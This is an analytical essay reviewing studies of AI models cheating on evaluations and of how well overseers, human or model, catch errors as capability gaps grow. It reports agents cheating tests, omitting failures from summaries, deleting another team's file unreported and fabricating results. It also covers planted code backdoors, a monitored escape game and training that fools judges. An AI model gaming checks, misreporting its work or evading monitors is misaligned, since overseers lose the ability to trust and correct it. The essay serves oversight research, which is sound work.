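The Claude figure appears in an Anthropic table reproduced in *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*. By default, five Claude models cheated at rates between 37.5% and 45%. When the prompt told them not to cheat, Opus 4.7's rate fell to 12.5%, but the rate for its predecessor, Opus 4.6, fell only to 37.5%. All ten percentages in the table are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 attempts per condition. If so, each figure near 45% has a margin of error of about 15 points, and the differences between the models' default rates mean very little. The instruction's effect on Opus 4.7 is large enough to take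 seriously.

The 45% and the 29% measure different things. A model can try to cheat a test and fail, or cheat and then admit it. A reader who sees the admission is unlikely to accept the work. In *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure*, which covers four models in 24 scenarios, agents often acknowledged taking a dishonest route. GPT-5-mini cheated consistently once a task became impossible, while Llama-4-maverick rarely did.

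Impossible tasks are also only one end of the difficulty scale, so these rates don't measure how quickly bad work increases as tasks get harder. Ordinary failure does seem to rise steadily with difficulty. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 41 real bugs from its own research, each of which had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix, and the model became less reliable as the estimated time a human would need increased.

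Longer outputs have a similar effect. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. For example, if an answer makes ten claims, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With thirteen claims at 4% each, it is 41%. The share of wrong outputs can therefore fall when counted by claim but rise when counted by answer.

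Cheating rates on ordinary tasks vary widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and describes one of the cases. An agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a large file that another team was still using and filed no report, so whoever assigned the task might see only that there was more space.

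The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, comes from a remark about what such results imply for higher stakes. The remark may well be right, but it is another extrapolation, and the cheating rate alone cannot confirm it.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers tests in which models must find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, within set rules. Every model tried to cheat at least sometimes, and the rate showed no clear trend with capability. AISI thinks the details of each model's training matter a great deal. It also notes that the consequences could grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because more capable models may cheat in ways that are more damaging and harder to detect.

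The results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 are consistent with this. Anthropic gave models a record of partly failed coding work, presented as their own, and asked for a summary. Opus 4.8 left out the important failures 3.7% of the time. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considers the more capable model, left them out 27.6% of the time. On a separate test with deliberately confusing code, Opus 4.8 never gave a wrong answer through careless investigation, while Opus 4.7 did so 25% of the time. Anthropic warns that these short, simple tests are less predictive of behavior on long tasks, where such failures are most likely.

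GPT-5.6 Sol's results illustrate how much the setting matters. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the model attempted to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's tests. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that on real coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, it did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as making up research results, in about 1 task in 400. The first rate is about fifty times the second, partly because AISI and OpenAI counted different things.

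Agents also cheat more after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. On a new problem where they saw no teammates' work, 70% of those agents cheated again, against 32% of agents that had previously seen an empty record. A rate measured on agents working alone could therefore be far too low for agents working in teams.

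Cheating can also distort measurements of how often a model is wrong, because benchmarks usually rely on automatic checks. The evaluation group METR tried to estimate the length of task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle, measured by how long the task would take a person. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR considers none of these values reliable.

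*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports enough detail to calculate both rates for an automatic check. Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task legitimately only 26.1% of the time, so the check wrongly accepted 15.4% of all runs. Since 73.9% of runs were failures or cheats, the check's fooling rate was 15.4 ÷ 73.9, or about 21%. Repeating this calculation for human raters would mean showing them the same runs and counting how many of the failures and cheats they accept.

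## How detection changes as models outgrow their raters

Plotting the fooling rate against the capability gap requires a common scale for the model and whoever checks it, which the rater experiments lacked. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) built such a scale using the chess rating system. They had 14 language models compete in games where one player, called Houdini, tries to get something past an overseer, called the Guard.

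### One scale for overseers and opponents

Nearly every model played both roles against every other model. From the resulting win rates, Engels and colleagues fitted two Elo ratings per model for each game, one as overseer and one as opponent, because a model may be good at hiding faults and poor at finding them. If E_G is the overseer's rating and E_H is the opponent's, the overseer wins with probability

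p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

The overseer's chance of winning depends only on the difference in ratings. It is 50% when the ratings are equal, about 9% when the overseer is 400 points behind, and about 1% when the overseer is 800 points behind.

If losing a game means accepting something wrong, then 1 − p is a fooling rate, and the formula is one candidate for F(g), where g is measured in points of skill at the task. Other curves may fit the same data just as well.

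A forecaster usually knows how capable a new model is in general, and not how good it will be at hiding a fault in a program. Engels and colleagues therefore link each task rating to a general rating, A, with a line that has a flat part at each end:

- E = E_low when A is below A₁
- E = E_low + m(A − A₁) when A is between A₁ and A₂
- E = E_high when A is above A₂

Below a general rating of A₁, a player is too weak for extra ability to help, like a toddler at chess. Between A₁ and A₂, each point of general rating adds m points of task rating. Above A₂, extra ability no longer helps, as with perfect tic-tac-toe players. The general ratings come from Chatbot Arena.

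The researchers tried this on a counting game in which players take turns adding one to four to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The ratings were flat for weak models, rose for stronger ones, and levelled off once models had found the winning strategy. The game has a known solution, so the ratings were certain to reach a ceiling. Nobody knows where the ceiling is for hiding errors from a reader or for finding them.

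### When a growing gap matters

On the sloping parts, the ratings are E_G = a_G + m_G·A_G for the overseer and E_H = a_H + m_H·A_H for the opponent. If the opponent's general rating is Δ points higher, substituting A_H = A_G + Δ gives

E_H − E_G = (a_H − a_G) + (m_H − m_G)·A_G + m_H·Δ

The general gap, Δ, appears only in the last term, multiplied by the opponent's slope, m_H, so the same gap can have no effect on one task and a large effect on another. If the overseer and opponent start evenly matched and the opponent then gains 400 points of general ability, the overseer's chance of winning stays at 50% when m_H is 0, but falls to 24% when m_H is 0.5, 9% when it is 1, and 1% when it is 2.

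The overseer's slope matters when overseers improve too. If both sides gain 400 points, an overseer with a slope of 1 gains 200 points of task rating on an opponent with a slope of 0.5. If the slopes are swapped, the overseer loses 200 points to its opponent.

Human raters' general ability stays roughly constant while models improve, so a steep overseer's slope doesn't help them. For a fixed group of raters, the change in detection depends on how steeply the opponent's rating rises.

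### Slopes in four games

| Game | The overseer's task | Overseer's slope | Opponent's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers must identify the one hidden killer among them | Positive, the steeper of the two | Positive |
| Debate | A judge must pick the true answer after hearing both sides | Positive | About zero |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must spot a fault planted in a program | Nearly flat | Steep |
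| Wargames | A monitor must stop a simulated AI from escaping | Positive | About zero |

The Debate row shows results on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Two other question sets gave similar results, but on a fourth, BoolQ, neither side's rating changed much with general ability. Only 20 questions came from each set. The paper describes the opponent's flat slope as an expected result of the adversarial format, presumably because a stronger model is better at arguing both the true side and the false one.

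Engels and colleagues describe the opponent's rating in Wargames as mostly constant in their paper, but as rising more slowly than the overseer's in their online summary, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. A third model narrates the game and decides whether the AI escaped, so the flat slope could partly reflect how that model narrates. The researchers tried changing the rules so that stronger opponents would do better, with little success.

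Backdoor Code is closest to the work that programming raters do. The opponent alters a correct solution to a contest problem so that it still passes the hidden tests but fails on one input of the opponent's choosing. It gets up to five attempts to produce a working backdoor. The overseer then reads the code five times, and the majority verdict counts. Even the strongest opponents succeeded barely more than 50% of the time against the weakest overseers.

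The opponent's slope was steep because stronger models wrote more working backdoors, which raised the share of bad outputs. When Engels and colleagues examined only the working backdoors, those from stronger models were no more likely to get past the overseer, so the fooling rate did not rise with capability.

A model can earn a higher Elo rating without being harder to catch. Suppose one model produces a working backdoor on 30% of problems and another on 60%, and the overseer misses 40% of working backdoors from either. The models win 12% and 24% of their games, so the Elo formula puts the second about 146 points ahead. A rating based on wins therefore combines both factors of the accepted-error rate: how often a model produces a working backdoor and how often the overseer misses it. A forecaster who wants F(g) needs to separate them.

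Even the flat fooling rate needs careful interpretation. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the backdoors were often obvious to people, because they only had to pass automatic tests. In the procedure they describe, overseers also never see clean programs, so an overseer that called everything suspicious would win every game, though a real reviewer who rejected all code would be useless. Differences between overseers may therefore partly reflect how readily each model flags code.

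### What the chained figures mean

The paper's main figures are success rates at a general gap of 400 points: 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. These are estimates for chains of overseers, not for one overseer against one opponent. In a chain, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one.

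Suppose a chain has n links that divide the general gap Δ into equal steps. One failure anywhere breaks the chain, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each link:

P(n) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

In the simplest case, both slopes are 1. Let b be the overseer's head start, meaning the number of task points by which an overseer outrates an opponent of equal general ability. At each link, the opponent is Δ/n points more able, so it leads by Δ/n − b. Every link then has the same chance of success, and the product becomes

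P(n) = [1 + 10^((Δ/n − b)/400)]^(−n)

Adding a link makes each contest easier but creates another place to fail. Which effect is larger depends on the head start, as these values for a 400-point gap show.

| Links | No head start | Head start of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

Each extra link in a chain of overseers lowers the chance of success when there is no head start, but a chain can do far better than a single overseer when the head start is large. For a gap of 1,200 points and a head start of 800, one overseer succeeds 9% of the time and a chain of seven succeeds 83% of the time.

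When the slopes differ, the opponent's lead changes by (m_H − m_G)·Δ/n from one link to the next. If the overseer's slope is steeper, as in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, later links are easier for the overseer, and longer chains become worthwhile as the gap grows. In Backdoor Code, where the opponent's slope is steeper, two links are best for a middle range of gaps and one is best for larger gaps.

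Engels and colleagues tried chains of 1 to 20 links and reported the best result. A single overseer facing a 400-point gap could therefore do no better than the reported figures, and might do worse.

The 51.7% figure for Debate is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks at random is right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other three games, so the Debate figure is much less impressive than it looks beside theirs. As the gap grows, the estimate for Debate settles near 50%. The researchers' online summary puts success close to zero by a gap of about 1,000 points, but that can be true only of the other games.

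All four figures are also extrapolations. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a spread of 274 points, so no two models in the experiment were 400 points apart. The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue straight, with no plateau.

Multiplying the chances also assumes that the links are independent, and the researchers warn that real links may not be. For example, a trick that works on one overseer may work on the next. I think a bigger difficulty is that the chain needs the model overseen in one game to be a trustworthy overseer in the next, and catching that model's backdoor does not make it trustworthy.

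### Stronger persuaders, alone and opposed

Other experiments varied how persuasive the stronger model was and measured the effect on the judge's accuracy. In *consultancy*, one model argues for a single answer and the judge decides whether to believe it, much as a rater does with a chatbot's answer. In *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers. Greater persuasiveness can raise the judge's accuracy in one setup and lower it in the other.

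In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges two-choice questions about stories that only the arguing models could read. They made the arguing models more persuasive by having them write several arguments and keeping the most convincing. A model judge's accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, but rose as debaters did.

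Consultancy has to fail if the consultant becomes persuasive enough. Khan and colleagues assigned the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, so a consultant who always convinced the judge would leave accuracy at 50% and the fooling rate at 100%. In debate, the judge has to reject one side, so the debaters can't both always win.

Khan and colleagues also tested human judges, using only the most persuasive models. People got 88% right in debate and 78% in consultancy, against 60% with no help. In consultancy, the fooling rate, or the share of wrong answers that people accepted, was at most 44%, because the overall error rate of 22% is the average of the error rates on right and wrong answers. Model judges got 54% right in consultancy, so their fooling rate could have been as high as 92%.

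In that experiment, the debaters' only advantage over the judge was access to the story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. All the judges were models. Stronger debaters again made the judge more accurate, but the effect was small and was clearest where the judge could not see the source text. Some of the benefit in the earlier experiment probably came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge could not otherwise see.

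Kenton and colleagues also studied consultants that argued for the answers they would have chosen themselves. This is closer to ordinary use, because the wrong answers are the model's own mistakes. The judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong, so their approval was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. The judges also did worse against these mistakes than against wrong answers the researchers assigned. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. If so, experiments that assign wrong answers understate how often a model's own errors fool its judges.

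A weak judge may also be unable to tell a good adviser from a poor one. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared two model judges, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B, on claims about Covid and climate. Consultants arguing for the wrong side cut both judges' accuracy sharply. GPT-4o did better with a stronger consultant than with a weaker one, while strong and weak consultants swayed Qwen equally. This could be a plateau of the kind Engels and colleagues describe, since better arguments can't do much more to mislead a judge that already believes almost any fluent argument.

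The best format may change with the gap too. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two consultants work through their disagreement step by step instead of debating. In a comparison that used only one pair of consultants, this beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judge but lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for two stronger ones. An agreed answer is easier for a weak judge to follow, but if both consultants make the same mistake, the judge may get no warning.

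*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closest to measuring a fooling rate. One model solves a problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether it is right. The judge sees the whole problem, and tests or hidden answers determine whether the solution is actually right. The table compares this setup with one that has no critic, where the first model simply defends its answer. The score averages how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones.

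| Solver and judge | Share each can solve alone | Difference | Effect of the critic on the judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 8.5 points | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 8.7 points | no clear effect |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65.2%, 52.0% | 13.2 points | no clear effect |
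| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | 31.7 points | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | 50.0 points | +14.0 |

In the three pairs where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10 points. The first two rows have almost the same gap in solving ability but opposite results, so the gap alone can't predict the effect.

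Elasky and colleagues found two other differences between the pairs. Where the critic helped, it was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic was no better than the judge. Adding it also reduced the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking, from between 67% and 82% to between 16% and 31%. The researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis, and it is a reasonable one, but it rests on only five pairs.

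These results come from particular formats and may not carry over to others. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that existing debate experiments do not generalise to other ways of collecting human feedback. A favourable slope in debate is therefore weak evidence about raters who read a single answer with no opposing argument.

### Finding errors without an argument

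A simpler test involves no persuasion. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one small model answer questions and a second model read the answers. They measured the probability the second model assigned to each word, because low probabilities may indicate a wrong answer.

They scored this signal by the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more surprising than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then compared the scores with the accuracy gap between the two models, across 12 to 15 model pairs per task.

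| Task | Correlation between gap and detection | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, trivia questions | +0.63 | 0.03 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions | +0.12 | 0.71 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | −0.22 | 0.43 |

On TriviaQA, detection was better when the reader was much more accurate than the answerer. Gorbett and Jana's explanation is that the reader must know facts the answerer lacks, and two similar models often lack the same facts. For one pair of models with nearly equal accuracy, the detection score was 0.42, slightly worse than guessing.

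On MMLU, the gap made no visible difference. The best result, 0.90, came from two models of the same size but different families, with OLMo-7B answering and Qwen-7B reading. Models from different families make different mistakes, and one model can apparently notice another's mistakes without being much stronger.

The TriviaQA result is fairly fragile. The same seven models appear in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and a p-value of 0.03 is weaker evidence when it is the lowest of three. A more basic limit is that the reader was never the less accurate model in any of these results, so the capability gap was always at or below zero. The results suggest that detection on some tasks may decline as the answerer catches up with the reader, but they don't show what happens after the answerer overtakes it.

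Gorbett and Jana also tested a check that takes more computation, in which the second model answers the question itself and the two answers are compared. On the mathematics problems, this scored 0.90, against 0.62 for surprise. The method depends heavily on how good the checker is at the task. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, its checker solves 60% of the same problems, their successes are independent, and their wrong answers never match. The checker then disagrees with all of the model's wrong answers, which are 5% of the total, and with 40% of its right ones, which are another 38%. The check flags every error, but about 88% of the disagreements are false alarms, and it can't separate these from the real errors.

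### From model judges to people

Most of these slopes come from models judging other models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether people respond the same way. They collected judgments from 507 people and several models on little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments in every case, and each person chose between two statements before and after reading them.

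People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After a consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. Debate's effect varied among the model judges, even though the arguments were the same. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

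The title states the contrast more strongly than the numbers support. The people who read debates happened to start well below 50% accuracy, so some of their gain could come from abandoning a mistaken first guess. The percentages imply only about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the nine-point difference in their final accuracy could easily be chance. The model judges also started with far more knowledge of the topics, so a bad argument could reduce their accuracy by more.

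No fixed correction converts a model judge's accuracy into a person's. In the consultancies run by Khan and colleagues, where neither people nor model judges had the story, people were 24 points more accurate. In those run by Carro and colleagues, where the model already knew the subject, people finished at 48.8% accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4 at 76.6%.

The opponents are also unusual, because Engels and colleagues told them to win and most of the debate experiments assign someone a false answer to defend. Developers train these models to be honest, so they may lie less skilfully than a model trained to mislead, and Claude 3.5 Haiku often refused to play Wargames. Unskilled lying and refusals would make the measured rates underestimate how often a determined deceiver fools raters. The rates could be too high for a model that makes honest mistakes and doesn't hide them, although the results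 from Kenton and colleagues suggest that honest mistakes can also be very convincing.

Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of general ability because visitors to the site vote for the answer they prefer, so a model can gain points by being more appealing without being more capable. Some of the apparent effect of capability on oversight could therefore be an effect of appeal, and a forecast of fooling rates needs to separate the two. The experiment also included no model stronger than an early 2025 version of GPT-4o, which is far behind the best models of late 2026.

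People have no Arena rating, so a 400-point gap between a human rater and a model has no direct meaning. But people could earn a task rating by playing the overseer. Suppose a group of programmers catches 70% of one model's working backdoors. The Elo formula puts them 400 × log₁₀(0.7/0.3), or about 147 points, ahead of the model. If the next model is 200 points more capable in general, it would still fool them 30% of the time with an opponent's slope of 0, but 43% with a slope of 0.5 and 58% with a slope of 1. Engels and colleagues did not test human overseers, so the slope against them is still unmeasured.

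## How training selects the errors that raters miss

The rate at which programmers miss faults in a model's ordinary programs might not hold for the programs people receive, because developers train models on ratings, or have them write several answers and keep the one that scores best. Both practices favour wrong answers that look right over ones that look wrong, so the fooling rate can rise even if the capability gap stays the same.

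### Keeping the best of many answers

Suppose a rater accepts 5% of a model's wrong answers. A developer has the model write n answers to each question and submits one that the rater would accept, if there is one. If every answer is wrong and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is 5% for one answer, 64% for 20 and 99.4% for 100. The rater judges each answer exactly as before, but the fooling rate on submitted answers has risen almost twentyfold. (In practice the developer would rely on a reward model's imperfect guess at what the rater will accept, so the rise would be slower.)

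The example assumes that the model cannot produce a right answer. The table drops that assumption. The rater accepts 90% of right answers and still accepts 5% of wrong ones, and the developer submits a randomly chosen answer that the rater would accept.

| Share of the model's answers that are right | Accepted errors, 1 answer | Accepted errors, 100 answers | Accepted right answers, 100 answers |
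|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 99.4% | 0% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 84% | 15% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 33% | 67% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 5% | 95% |

When the developer can choose from 100 answers, the fooling rate is above 99% in every row, because the developer almost never has to submit one that the rater would reject. But accepted errors range from 5% to 99% of outputs. Selection increases accepted errors most on questions the model almost never answers correctly.

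The example also assumes that the chances are independent. If the model makes the same mistake in all 100 answers, the developer really has only one answer to choose from. Raters may also be easy to fool on some questions and impossible to fool on others. If p is the chance that a wrong answer to a given question passes, the fooling rate after selection is

1 − average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all questions

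Suppose p is 10% on half the questions and zero on the rest, so the average is still 5%. The fooling rate is then 44% with 20 answers and can never exceed 50%. In the extreme case, the rater accepts every wrong answer on 5% of questions and none on the rest, so the fooling rate stays at 5% despite selection. An average rate of 5% fits all of these cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need raters to judge many wrong answers to the same question.

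### Curves that rise and then fall

Selection can also help at first and do harm later. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a hypothetical model has three possible answers to a prompt, and the reward depends on both an answer's true acceptability and an irrelevant feature.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Reward |
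|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward looks sound on ordinary outputs because A scores higher than B and C hardly ever appears. Choosing the highest-reward answer out of four raises average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.84, because A replaces B. With more answers to choose from, C appears more often, and it has the highest reward whenever it appears. Average acceptability falls to 0.73 with 20 answers and 0.47 with 100.

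In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured curves of this shape in language models. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to predict its preferences, optimised answers against a small model's scores, and tracked how the large model's scores changed.

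They measured optimisation pressure by how far the optimised outputs had moved from the starting model's. Their distance, d, is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For the best of n answers, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 1.4 for 20 answers, 1.9 for 100 and 2.4 for 1,000. The true score, R, followed one formula for best-of-n selection and another for reinforcement learning:

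best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much early optimisation helps and β how much later optimisation hurts. Under best-of-n selection, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they tolerated more optimisation.

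Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for 60,000. This is encouraging for extrapolation, although 60 times as many answers increases the distance d by only 30%. They also found that models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters exploited the reward model about equally, and their true scores peaked at almost the same distance. Greater capability therefore did not speed up exploitation, at least across these two sizes.

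Neither result gives a fooling rate, because the experiment treated the large reward model's scores as the truth and so had no cases of a person approving an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues call this the study's main limitation. They also advise caution in extrapolating, because their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately and the curves may not hold for models that can.

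*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three possible curves besides a rise and fall: steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains why an imperfect reward can be harmless. If a reward model scores every answer exactly one point too high, it still ranks the answers correctly, so selection does no damage. Errors do damage only when they favour bad answers over good ones.

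More human feedback delays the decline, but the benefit grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model supplying the true scores and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons as training data. The best attainable true score grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. In the paper's theory, doubling the attainable gain requires raising the number of relevant comparisons to about the fourth power, so a developer with 1,000 would need a trillion. The exact form is uncertain, because log M without the square root fitted the smallest reward models about equally well.

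Developers can also collect fresh ratings during training and update the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that, if α and β stay constant, splitting training into k rounds adds βd log k to the true score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), updates realigned a reward model that had learned only from an expert's numerical scores, but each time the model being trained over-optimised against it again within 200 training steps.

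### Fooling rates under training

Two studies from 2026 measured the fooling rate before and after training, with AI judges as the raters. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and learned from the verdicts. Its answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy near 20%. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (Wang, 2026) used the same collection of problems, but with judges separate from the model being trained.

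| Model trained | Judge | Fooling rate, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (Zhou) | itself | 65%, 91% | 21%, 20% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (Wang) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45%, 99% | 33%, 9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (Wang) | Qwen2.5-3B | 27%, 86% | 33%, 25% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (Wang) | Qwen2.5-7B | 16%, 47% | 33%, 33% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (Wang) | Qwen2.5-7B | 22%, 54% | 61%, 61% |

In every row, the fooling rate rose sharply without a sharp rise in accuracy. The wrong answers were mostly fluent. The 7B judge accepted one in which every step was correct except the last, where the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

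The capability gap explains these results poorly. The 3B judge was further ahead of the model it judged than the 7B judge was of the 1.5B model, yet training fooled the 3B judge about 3.5 times sooner. The judge's initial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones explains the results better. Judges that started out better at this tended to be fooled less deeply, with a correlation of −0.69 across 12 pairs. Wang cautions that 12 pairs are too few to separate the two explanations formally.

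A model can learn to fool judges far stronger than itself. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-120b as the ground truth and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Models trained against judges that scored answers immediately showed the familiar rise and fall in their gpt-oss-120b scores. An 8-billion-parameter model trained against judges that reasoned first earned very high scores from gpt-oss-120b, but by using a trick that fooled it. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the small model's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. So F(g) can be high even when g is well below zero, and a forecast has to specify the amount of selection as well as the gap.

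None of these experiments used human raters, and people might notice such a trick at once. They would probably be slower to notice the kind of failure in *Better Call Reward* (2026), where a model trained on legal questions wrote longer answers with more citations and legal jargon. Its answers to 141 of the 320 test questions went from right to wrong, and only 4 went from wrong to right.

Best-of-n selection can search for an answer that the grader happens to accept on each new question, but training carries over to new questions only if the model learns something reusable. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested this with a grader that accepted about 35% of wrong answers according to a fixed but patternless rule. After training, the grader accepted 83 to 85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35 to 36% of its wrong answers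 to new questions.

Grading errors that follow a pattern spread to new questions. When a grader favoured long answers, the model wrote long answers to new questions in all eight runs. When a judge rejected 11 of 12 right answers about the capitals of former states, the model then answered "I don't know" for 98% of such capitals that it had previously known. A human rater's occasional lapses are therefore less dangerous in training than a habit, such as trusting any argument with statistics in it.

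### Why AI errors may be harder to catch than human ones

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that errors in AI safety research will be harder for reviewers to catch when AI agents write it than when humans do, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. Human researchers also want approval, but training on human feedback optimises an agent's work for approval more strongly, so the errors that remain tend to be ones reviewers overlook.

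Agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent building a test of whether a model is scheming might name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model. Training would remove the strange mistakes that reviewers catch and leave the ones they miss, so some could persist even if many stand out.

Agents with the same weights and training data may share errors. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on a single assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, that chance is 20%. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to review carefully, and their solutions may eventually depend on arguments no person can follow.

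This is an argument rather than a measurement, and some parts of it are better supported than others. The experiments with AI judges support the claim about selection. There is some evidence that models share errors, but it concerns models as judges, not as authors. In Zhou's study, three judges from different model families all accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors were independent. After training, all three accepted 55% of the model's wrong answers, up from 44%, so adding judges gave limited protection. The claims about strange mistakes, volume and incomprehensible arguments are plausible, but nobody has compared how often reviewers catch matched AI and human errors. Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that many errors in current models' work are still fairly easy to catch.

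### When training raises accuracy instead

A model can also win approval by being right more often, and Zhou's arithmetic shows how much this matters:

approval rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × fooling rate − accuracy × share of right answers rejected

The approval rate can exceed accuracy by no more than the error rate. When Zhou's model was right about 21% of the time, training raised the difference between approval and accuracy to 73.5 points, close to the maximum of 79. When the model could reason step by step and was right 84% of the time, the difference was only 8.6 points, although the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training.

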